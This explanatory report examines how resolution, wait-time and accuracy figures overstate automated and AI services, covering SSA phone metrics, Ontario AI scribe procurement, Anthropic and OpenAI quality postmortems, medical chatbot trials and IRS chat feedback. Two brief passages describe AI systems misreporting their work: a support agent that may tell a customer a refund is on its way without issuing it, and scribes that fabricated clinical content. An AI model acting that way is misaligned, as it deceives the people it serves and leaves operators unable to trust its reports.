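There is little public evidence on how many assumed resolutions are real. In August 2026, forum user evidueMaker (2026) asked other Intercom customers whether they had checked, in a thread titled *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. evidueMaker worried that when someone reads a useless answer and emails three days later, the email starts a new conversation, so Intercom still counts the first one as resolved. Nobody in the thread had a figure for how often this happens.

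One participant had audited Fin's resolutions at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month. They typically found only a handful of cases where the customer was still struggling, and thought Fin had usually given a good answer that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked. Another participant had occasionally seen Fin record a resolution when the customer clearly still needed help, and blamed the operator's configuration. These are anecdotes, and some people in the thread sell audit tools or plan to. The first account deserves some weight because it came from someone who had read conversations.

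Another participant described a fuller check, in which the operator matches customers across email, phone and chat, flags anyone who got in touch again within 72 hours or seven days, and reads a sample to see whether the issue was the same. If the agent can issue refunds or cancel subscriptions, the operator also has to compare its replies with the payment records, because a customer who reads that a refund is on its way will probably leave satisfied even if the agent never issued it.

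The 2026 benchmark data from Contentsquare, an analytics company, are much less favourable. Conversations handled by bots alone were resolved 27% of the time, compared with 50% when people also took part. Bot-only conversations are contained by definition, so most contained conversations in these data were not resolved. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, because customers who reach a person may have different problems. Contentsquare is also a vendor, and its measure of resolution may not match Intercom's.

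Deflection figures can also mislead managers about how much work is left for staff. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes the bot as a tool for triaging incoming calls. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

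The employees' union disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that call volumes were rising and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. When the bank wouldn't disclose its call volumes, the union took it to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told the magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the staff. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

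The bank's claim and the union's could both be true. If demand rises by 5,000 calls a week and a bot takes 2,000 of them, staff still have 3,000 more to answer than before. A bot that fails to help could even cause some of the extra calls, because customers ring again, and each repeat call it deflected would count as another success. Nobody has published evidence that this happened at the bank, or that its bot gave wrong answers. The case does show that an operator can have a favourable deflection figure and still be wrong about how many staff it needs.

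Klarna, a Swedish payments company, rehired some of its customer service staff after replacing them with AI chatbots, according to Information Age. The rehiring suggests that managers expected too much of the chatbots, but it doesn't show how many customers got a bad answer.

### An hour on hold becomes 16 minutes

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits and runs a national phone line. During 2025 it increasingly emphasised the average speed of answer as its measure of waiting time. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts this at 15.9 minutes for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, down from 27.9 the year before. But callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average.

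The difference comes from callbacks, as SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, explains. SSA offers a callback when it expects the wait to exceed five minutes. If the caller accepts the first offer, SSA counts their wait as zero. In the fiscal year, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who held and made 23.8 million callbacks. Treating all the callbacks as zeros gives:

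(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 0 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million ≈ 16.6 minutes

This is close to the published figure but won't match it exactly, because the inputs are rounded and because SSA does count hold time for callers who turn down the first offer and accept a later one.

People who chose a callback waited 109 minutes on average. If the formula counted those waits as 109 minutes instead of zero, the average time to reach an employee would be about 95 minutes, six times the published figure. That would overstate the burden, since people can do other things while they wait for a callback. SSA describes the average speed of answer as time spent actively waiting on hold, and a zero is defensible under that definition. But the public would naturally read the figure as the time it takes to get through. According to Nextgov, the agency and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, used "wait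 time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably.

Counting callbacks as zeros also means that the average can fall without anyone getting through sooner. If every caller has to wait an hour, the average speed of answer is 30 minutes when half of them choose a callback and 12 minutes when 80% do. A growing share of callbacks may have kept the average nearly flat between October 2024 and June 2025. It went from 12.7 minutes to 13.3, while the average wait for callers who held rose from about 51 minutes to 64.5.

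SSA could have avoided the confusion by publishing hold time and callback time separately, as it did in March 2025. It still showed live figures for both in June, but in July it removed almost everything except the average speed of answer, the number of callers served, the calls handled through automation and the share of calls answered within various times. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that Bisignano told lawmakers the wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling.

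### Calls that leave the average

SSA's average speed of answer covers only callers who reached an employee or completed a callback. Of the 93.5 million calls to the line in the fiscal year, about 25 million ended without service, and SSA's wait times exclude all of them. Some callers hung up while on hold. Others missed three callback attempts, or heard a message to try again later because the queues were full. SSA also cancelled any callbacks that its staff had not made by the end of the day.

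Leaving these calls out lowers the average wait if people facing the longest waits are the most likely to give up. Turning callers away can also lower it by shortening the queue for everyone else. In March 2025, 29.4% of the callers who wanted an employee got the busy message, yet the average speed of answer improved from 26.1 minutes in February to 19.7 minutes. SSA also served more callers in March than in any other month of the year, so rejected calls may explain only part of the improvement.

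The success rate is only 58% when it includes the failures. Of about 57 million calls that reached an employee, ended while the caller was waiting for one, or got a busy message, 33.1 million reached an employee. This rate counts calls, so someone who hung up three times before getting through appears as three failures and one success. The share of people who never got through is therefore probably lower than 42%, but SSA's published figures don't show it.

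Operators of commercial systems can change the denominator more casually. Microsoft's analytics page lets them hide categories such as abandoned sessions from a chart, then recalculates the percentages for the rest. The company warns about this in a note, but someone who sees only a screenshot of the chart might not realise that the failures are missing.

### Asking only the callers who reached a person

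The Social Security Administration's new phone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The agency counts callers as served whether an employee or automation handled the call. By that count, it served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before.

Automation accounts for more than the whole increase in callers served. The year-on-year figures imply that SSA served about 41 million callers in 2024 and that employees handled roughly 37 or 38 million of them. In 2025, employees handled 33 million. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures come from a different phone system and the auditors did not check them. Even so, the claim that SSA served many more people depends on whether the automated answers helped.

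SSA's caller survey could have provided some evidence, but the agency doesn't survey callers who dealt only with automation. The survey asks whether the agency resolved the caller's issue on the first contact, and 87% of those who answered in fiscal year 2025 said yes. Employees handled about 35% of all calls, so the 87% comes from a subset of those calls and doesn't measure the chatbot's performance.

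Even if the 87% held for every call that an employee handled, the overall resolution rate could be almost anywhere from 31% to 68% of calls, mostly because we don't know how many calls the automation resolved. The rate would be 31% if the automation resolved none of the calls it handled and 68% if it resolved all of them. Both figures count calls that received no service as unresolved.

There is reason to doubt the higher figure. SSA classes a call as abandoned in the automated system if the caller hangs up before giving a response or completing a task, so a caller who selects an option, hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up would seem to count as served. KFF Health News reports that John McGing, a former SSA employee, called with an unusual question about preventing overpayments to his son. The bot kept giving him canned answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through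 to a person. If he had hung up before then, SSA might have counted him among the 68 million.

One caller's experience can't show how often this happens. SSA says it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems. It also collects feedback about automation through its website, but an unhappy caller is less likely to leave feedback there than if the phone system had asked for it. The agency has no published error rate for the chatbot and no survey result that could substitute for one.

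### What the auditors found accurate

The inspector general nevertheless concluded that SSA's published phone metrics were accurate and that its service had improved. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and compared them with the ones on the agency's website. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who requested the audit, had also asked whether the public information was complete, but the main conclusion covers only its accuracy.

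Until April 2025, SSA counted each automated response as a separate call, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about office locations was counted as two calls. SSA corrected the method, and the auditors accept the figures from May onwards. They did not audit the phone system or check whether the chatbot's answers were right.

The evidence that service improved is fairly strong for people who reached an employee. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average speed of answer fell from 12.7 to 7 minutes, the average time on hold from about 51 to 19 minutes, and the average callback time from 109 to 62 minutes. Calls abandoned in the queue fell from 1.6 million a month to 911,000. These figures don't all share the flaws of the average speed of answer, so the way SSA calculates that metric can't be the only reason for the improvement.

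But the improvement came from staffing as well as AI. In July 2025, SSA assigned about 1,000 field office employees to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in a month. Those employees could not serve visitors on the days they answered calls. SSA's managers said they had seen no major problems at the offices, but the auditors didn't check. If visitors did wait longer, a metric that covers only the phone line would show an improvement without counting those delays.

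Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had "lied about call wait times". Bisignano said the audit confirmed "historic progress". The audit doesn't fully support either claim. It doesn't say that anyone lied, and deliberate concealment is hard to prove because SSA kept collecting the figures it had removed from its website and gave them to the auditors. But SSA chose to remove the less flattering figures, which left the public with a correct number that most people would misunderstand.

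### Accuracy as 20 points out of 530

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and write notes for patients' records. Supply Ontario, the province's public procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which health professionals can buy one. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose the vendors.

Vendors first declared that their systems met certain requirements, including the ability to produce comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points, with a pass mark of 371, or 70%. No single criterion had a minimum score at this stage.

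| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal, including bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security, including risk assessments and audit reports | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
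| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy accounted for slightly under 4% of the total points. A vendor whose notes earned no accuracy points could still pass by earning 73% of the other 510 points, compared with 69% for a vendor with a perfect accuracy score. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 points for accuracy, and would have passed comfortably without those 12.

Presence in Ontario was worth almost eight times as much as the accuracy of a vendor's notes. A vendor with no points for presence could reach the pass mark of 371 only with full marks for everything else. In effect, a vendor could not fail for inaccurate notes alone.

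The auditor general recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the increase in weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. This argument has some merit because vendors had to meet the mandatory requirements before scoring began, but Supply Ontario relied on the vendors' own declarations at that stage.

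Supply Ontario accepted the second part, a minimum score, which would do more good than giving accuracy more weight. Even if accuracy counted for five times as much, a vendor could score zero on it and still pass. With a pass mark of 70%, a zero would guarantee failure only if accuracy carried more than 30% of the points. A minimum score for accuracy would fail a vendor that scored zero, whatever the weight. However, Supply Ontario replied that the new thresholds will ensure an emphasis on "security and privacy controls" and did not mention accuracy, so it isn't clear that future vendors will have to meet a minimum score for the accuracy of their notes.

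### What the scribes got wrong

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor ran them through its system and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from two public health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, assessed them. All 20 approved vendors had at least one kind of inaccuracy:

- Nine systems fabricated content. Examples included a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned and a statement that there were "no masses found".
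- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These errors were counted in procurement tests, not in clinics, and they don't give an error rate per note. Each system produced only two notes, and a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for all 12 drug errors. But the vendors generated the notes offline and unobserved. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. If any did, the test made their systems look more accurate than they were.

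Doctors object to the audit mainly because physicians are responsible for reviewing these notes before using them, as several point out in Glauser (2026), *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, adds that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have since become much more accurate. Both points are fair, because the errors that matter most to patients are those that remain after the doctor's review, and the 2024 results are a poor guide to the accuracy of current scribes.

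A doctor who reads a note soon after the visit can also catch mistakes more easily than most chatbot users, because they took part in the conversation. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that he had corrected one note that said a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and another that said a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink. He had not noticed any errors in the summaries. But a missing detail about a patient's mental health is probably harder to spot than a wrong country.

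Careful review also takes up some of the time that a scribe is bought to save. Glauser cites a US study of five academic medical centres in which scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Saving time is a real benefit, and doctors also say scribes let them pay more attention to patients. But if a clinic judged its scribe by time saved, the scribe would score best with doctors who approved every note without reading it.

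Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed a note. The auditor general recommended such a step, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore whether it was feasible for future purchases. A confirmation box would record the doctor's click, which is easier to measure than whether they read the note. Comparing the scribe's draft with the version the doctor saved would be more informative, but it would still miss every error the doctor overlooked.

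## Why do developers' own tests miss faults that users notice?

Supply Ontario tested each scribe on two recordings. Developers of large language models run far bigger tests before they release a change, and often try it on a small group of users first. Even so, users sometimes notice faults in a released change before the developers do. Anthropic has described two such episodes in detail.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the software that serves Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had a similar effect in March and April 2026. None of the six faults was in a model itself.

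| Fault | How long it lasted | What users saw | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 go to the wrong servers | 42 days, from 5 August 2025 | Worse answers, sometimes several in a row | User reports |
| Misconfigured servers corrupt the output | 8 days, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Investigation of the user reports |
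| A compiler bug discards the likeliest next word | About 17 days, from 25 or 26 August | A prompt that worked once might fail the next time | The same investigation, then reports about a second model |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 34 days, from 4 March 2026 | The tool seemed less intelligent | User reports |
| Claude Code keeps deleting its earlier reasoning | 15 days, from 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | User reports, which took over a week to trace to a cause |
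| An instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | 4 days, from 16 April | Worse code | A broader set of tests |

Anthropic's tests measured how much intelligence was lost by reasoning less, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind. The tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company thought this was a good trade. Many users disagreed. Anthropic added several notices telling people they could change the setting, but most kept the default.

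### A small fault in a large average

The routing error began when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the affected answers were. Suppose that they fell from 90% correct to 50%, while all the others stayed at 90%. The average would then fall by:

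0.008 × (90 − 50) = 0.32 percentage points

To detect this drop, an engineer could give the old and new versions separate random sets of test items. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of items needed for each version is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0032² ≈ 138,000

The bracketed term comes from the two standards, 0.9 × 0.1 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong score, and 0.0032 is the drop. Because the drop is squared, detecting a fault that affects half as many requests takes four times as many items. A test with 1,000 items per version would flag this fault about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm.

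Developers can do better by testing both versions on the same items, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) recommends. Only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong show which version is better. In the example, about 38,000 items would be enough if 5% of them flip in this way. Kübler and colleagues detected drops as small as 0.3% with this method.

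Testing each group of servers separately would help far more. It takes about 20 items per group to tell 90% from 50%. But the engineer has to know which groups to compare, and the test requests have to reach the servers the same way users' requests do. After the episode, Anthropic promised to test its production systems continuously to catch errors like this one, which suggests its regular tests hadn't gone through the faulty routing. If so, even 138,000 items would not have exposed the error.

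The average also conceals how unevenly a fault can affect users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. Imagine 1,000 users who send 100 requests each, with 0.8% of all requests (800) going to the wrong servers. If the errors are scattered at random, about 550 users are affected, most of them only once or twice. If the routing is perfectly sticky, all 800 errors fall on eight users, who could truthfully complain that the system had become useless even though the other 992 saw no change.

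The real fault grew after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the episode. On the example's assumptions, the average would have fallen by 6.4 points in that hour. A test with fewer than 500 items per version would probably have detected that drop if its items had been routed the same way as users' requests.

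### Why the reports looked like noise

Some users always complain, so developers have to detect a fault from an increase in complaints. Anthropic found the first reports in early August hard to distinguish from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. By then the other two faults had started or were about to start, with different symptoms on different platforms. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

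The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking it. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic gives two further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the mistake. The company's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that no user has reported. There are good reasons for such rules, but they make unreported failures harder to find.

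The 2026 faults overlapped as well. Each affected different users on a different schedule, and Anthropic again found the early reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. It began investigating in early March, before two of the three faults had been introduced, and didn't resolve the last one until 20 April.

### Staff builds and narrow test sets

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour by clearing the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

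This change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by staff. The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which few tests are likely to include. An experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal systems made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version.

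OpenAI had a similar problem with its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) says that public complaints rose for weeks while staff use and the main product metrics gave no immediate sign of a fault. The company moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

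The investigation missed at least one other fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes how Codex releases from October 2025 removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast numerical libraries. The programs still ran, but slowly and without a warning. In johnzfitch's benchmark, a calculation that should have taken about 0.24 seconds took 2.71. OpenAI had tested every version since 0.40, including 0.43, the first faulty release, and reported no drop in performance. Its test machines probably didn't have the affected library layouts. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, a day after johnzfitch reported the cause.

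Anthropic's tests missed the problem with the length limit because they were too narrow, as OpenAI's had been for the GPT-4o update. The company had told Claude to keep text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with the length limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a 3% drop in quality, but a single test can't establish that. If a developer runs enough tests, one will probably show a drop by chance, although this drop appeared with two different models.

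### Tests with nobody using the system

A system can work exactly as it did in testing and still fail its users if it was never tested with users. Medical AI tests, for example, usually give the model an orderly case description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that producing this description is part of a doctor's job. These tests therefore skip the stage in which the doctor asks questions, challenges the patient's own explanation and decides which details matter.

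Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people do this for themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

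| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better at choosing a response than the control group, most of whom used search engines or trusted websites. The control group was better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

The transcripts show two points where the models' knowledge was lost. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important details. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Second, users often failed to pick out the right condition from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were correct only 34% of the time. This loss was larger, since about half of the conversations that mentioned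 a relevant condition ended without the user naming one.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

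The participants were imagining an illness, so they had less reason to be thorough than someone who was actually ill. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly. The study is good evidence that testing a model alone can greatly overstate how much it helps people, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to chatbots in late 2026.

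*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google, suggests that the first loss can be reduced. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the chatbot's top five suggestions included it 77.7% of the time, according to an automated grader. In a subset of 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations.

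These results weaken the idea that ordinary people can't give a chatbot enough information, though they support Bean and colleagues' point that user-led conversations omit useful details. They don't address the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what the user concluded or did after reading it. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and Google was assessing its own system. No comparable trial has shown that newer models close the gap between what the model suggests and what the user decides.

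Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a study that used an exam-style format and found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Across five other models and 17 scenarios, accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style format and 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. The researchers who ran this comparison couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their more realistic test still had no real patients.

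### How far to trust the complaints

Developers have some reason to be sceptical when users say a model has got worse. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observed that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, while reporting a real fault that lasted 56.5 hours. The Decoder reported that when users complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model or the software that ran it.

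Some of the evidence that users circulated in 2026 was also poor. A widely shared benchmark appeared to show a steep fall in Claude's performance, but VentureBeat reported a researcher's objection that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Yet at least one of the real faults was active at the time, so weak evidence for a complaint doesn't show that it's wrong.

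Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, published a more serious analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. It found that Claude had begun to read less of the code before editing and needed more correction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably mistaken a change in the reasoning shown to users for a reduction in reasoning. The postmortem later confirmed three faults that could cause many of the reported symptoms. But these faults can't explain all of the change in Laurenzo's data, which began in late February, before the first fault.

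Nobody can calculate from these cases how often complaints are justified, because there is no complete list of complaint waves, and some complaints considered unfounded may have concerned faults that the developer never found. A clean test result is strong evidence against a fault only if the test would probably have detected it, and the 1,000-item test in the earlier example would miss the routing error 94% of the time. Checking that the model hasn't changed doesn't rule out a fault either, since all six of Anthropic's faults were outside the model.

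A surge in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate but not proof of a fault. Reports are most useful when they describe a specific failure that engineers can reproduce, as with the missing libraries in Codex. Anthropic says such reports, and those sent through its feedback command, allowed it to find the 2026 faults.

### What Anthropic said it would change

In 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on production systems and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. These measures address the routing error fairly directly, but they would not necessarily have caught the faults of the following spring. A continuous test would have triggered the deletion bug only if it included a pause of over an hour, and more frequent testing would not have helped with the length limit if the relevant test was missing from the set.

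After the second episode, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the tool's standing instructions, and measure the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence would have a longer trial period and then be released gradually. Anthropic also promised to improve its automated code reviewer. When it later gave the reviewer the faulty code and the surrounding software, the reviewer found the deletion bug with Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6.

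These changes match the causes Anthropic identified, and the gradual releases should limit how many people a missed fault affects. Anthropic's commitment on staff builds is vaguer than OpenAI's because it set no target for the share of staff it would cover. OpenAI's covered every employee until its Codex investigation ended. Anthropic also did not promise in either of its postmortems to publish the results of the new tests.

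## What do complaint and appeal channels miss?

Anthropic traced its 2026 faults partly because programmers sent it specific reports through a feedback command. People who deal with a tax chatbot or an insurer's software are often less able to report errors. They may have no channel for doing so, or one so slow or complicated that they give up. They may not know that an organisation has made a decision about them, that software played a part in it, or that they can object. Any report they do send may go unread.

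These conditions need different remedies. People who never learned of the decision won't use a new complaint form, and publicising the form won't help if the operator ignores complaints.

### The tax agency's chats

TIGTA found problems with feedback in both the IRS's rule-based chatbot and its live chats with human staff.

The IRS stopped offering a survey to live chat users in September 2022 and made the chat service permanent in June 2025 without replacing the survey. Officials said in April 2025 that a new one was coming, but by December the agency had still not submitted it to the White House budget office for the required clearance.

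The IRS neither collected nor reviewed the answers to its chatbot's survey. The survey asked whether the information was helpful, didn't allow comments, and appeared only when a session ended without a transfer to staff. Taxpayers who asked for a person because the chatbot had failed were therefore not surveyed about the chatbot or the live chat that followed. Even if the IRS had read every answer, it would have missed many of the people with the most to complain about. The Social Security Administration has the opposite gap, since it doesn't survey callers who dealt only with automation.

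The IRS also leaves some failures out of its statistics. If a taxpayer leaves the live chat queue before a staff member answers, the agency classes the chat as abandoned, gives the taxpayer no chance to comment and excludes the chat from its performance analysis.

| Outcome of live chat | Chats | Share of all chats | Share without abandoned chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% | 58% |
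| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% | 26% |
| Told to phone instead | 81,377 | 13% | 16% |
| Abandoned | 136,838 | 22% | Left out |

Both sets of percentages are rough, because staff sometimes entered several codes for one chat or none. The 46% also overstates how often staff resolved the problem, because "resolved or deflected" includes taxpayers they sent to another part of the IRS. Abandoned chats rose from about 34,000 in 2023 (January data were missing) to 103,000 in 2024, so excluding them hid more failures in 2024.

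The auditors typed 53 search terms into the chatbot, and for 44 (83%) it either didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code. The auditors counted rare and common terms equally, so the 83% doesn't measure how often taxpayers' searches failed. But the test took little effort, and IRS staff could have run it themselves at any time. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could choose only from preset options.

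The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It says it has fixed the broken links and inadequate responses, and has asked its vendor to add a box for written comments to the chatbot's survey. For the live chat survey, it committed only to evaluating the options and then making recommendations. TIGTA did not recommend that the IRS start reading the answers to the chatbot's existing survey. Federal rules require the agency to collect feedback and act on it, and already did before the audit.

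### People who don't know they can object

A decision can also go uncontested because the person doesn't know about it. In an older example that didn't involve a language model, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS from October 2013 to August 2015 to find fraud among people who had claimed benefits, often without human review. A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's account on the agency's website and allowed ten days for a reply. If none came, it issued a finding of fraud. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

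MiDAS treated a person's failure to respond as evidence of fraud, and a manager could easily have concluded from the lack of appeals that its findings were accurate. The agency later reviewed the findings, whether or not the person had appealed. By 2017 it had reversed about 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part, or about 70% overall. A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the case fraud, though some of the people may still have been overpaid. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

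People who do receive a decision may not know that they can challenge it. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, about 60% of insured Americans did not know they had a legal right to appeal a denied claim, and three-quarters did not know which government agency to call about an insurance problem (Medical Xpress, 2023). A survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found that fewer than half of the people with denials or billing problems had contested them. WESA's *Most U.S. adults don’t know they can fight insurance denials* (2024) reports that the most common reason for not contesting them was not knowing it was possible. These surveys cover insurance in general, where staff make many of the decisions, but an automated decision sent the same way would presumably be no easier to challenge.

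### The 90% claim against UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after a hospital stay and has used a program called nH Predict to do so. The program compares a patient with a database of past patients to forecast, among other things, how long they will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

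Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of care in a nursing facility and then stopped. His family appealed, lost, and then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate and other patients are suing the company. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the AI tool nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth uses it anyway because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

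The 90% figure is still circulating. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, responded to a "BREAKING" post about an AI with a 90% error rate by explaining that the number is the share of challenged denials that were reversed.

Neither number is good evidence about nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that patients win over 90% of appeals, meaning they believe it but haven't yet proved it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the claim and adds that it seems to rest on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market. The 0.2% comes from a KFF brief about 2021 plans that people bought for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Those aren't Medicare Advantage plans, and they mostly cover younger people.

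The complaint also gives a reason to doubt that a reversal proves an error. The plaintiffs allege that when a patient reaches the third of five possible appeal stages, a hearing before a judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay so that the case goes no further. If so, a reversal at that stage shows that the company preferred to pay rather than continue the case, whether or not the denial was wrong.

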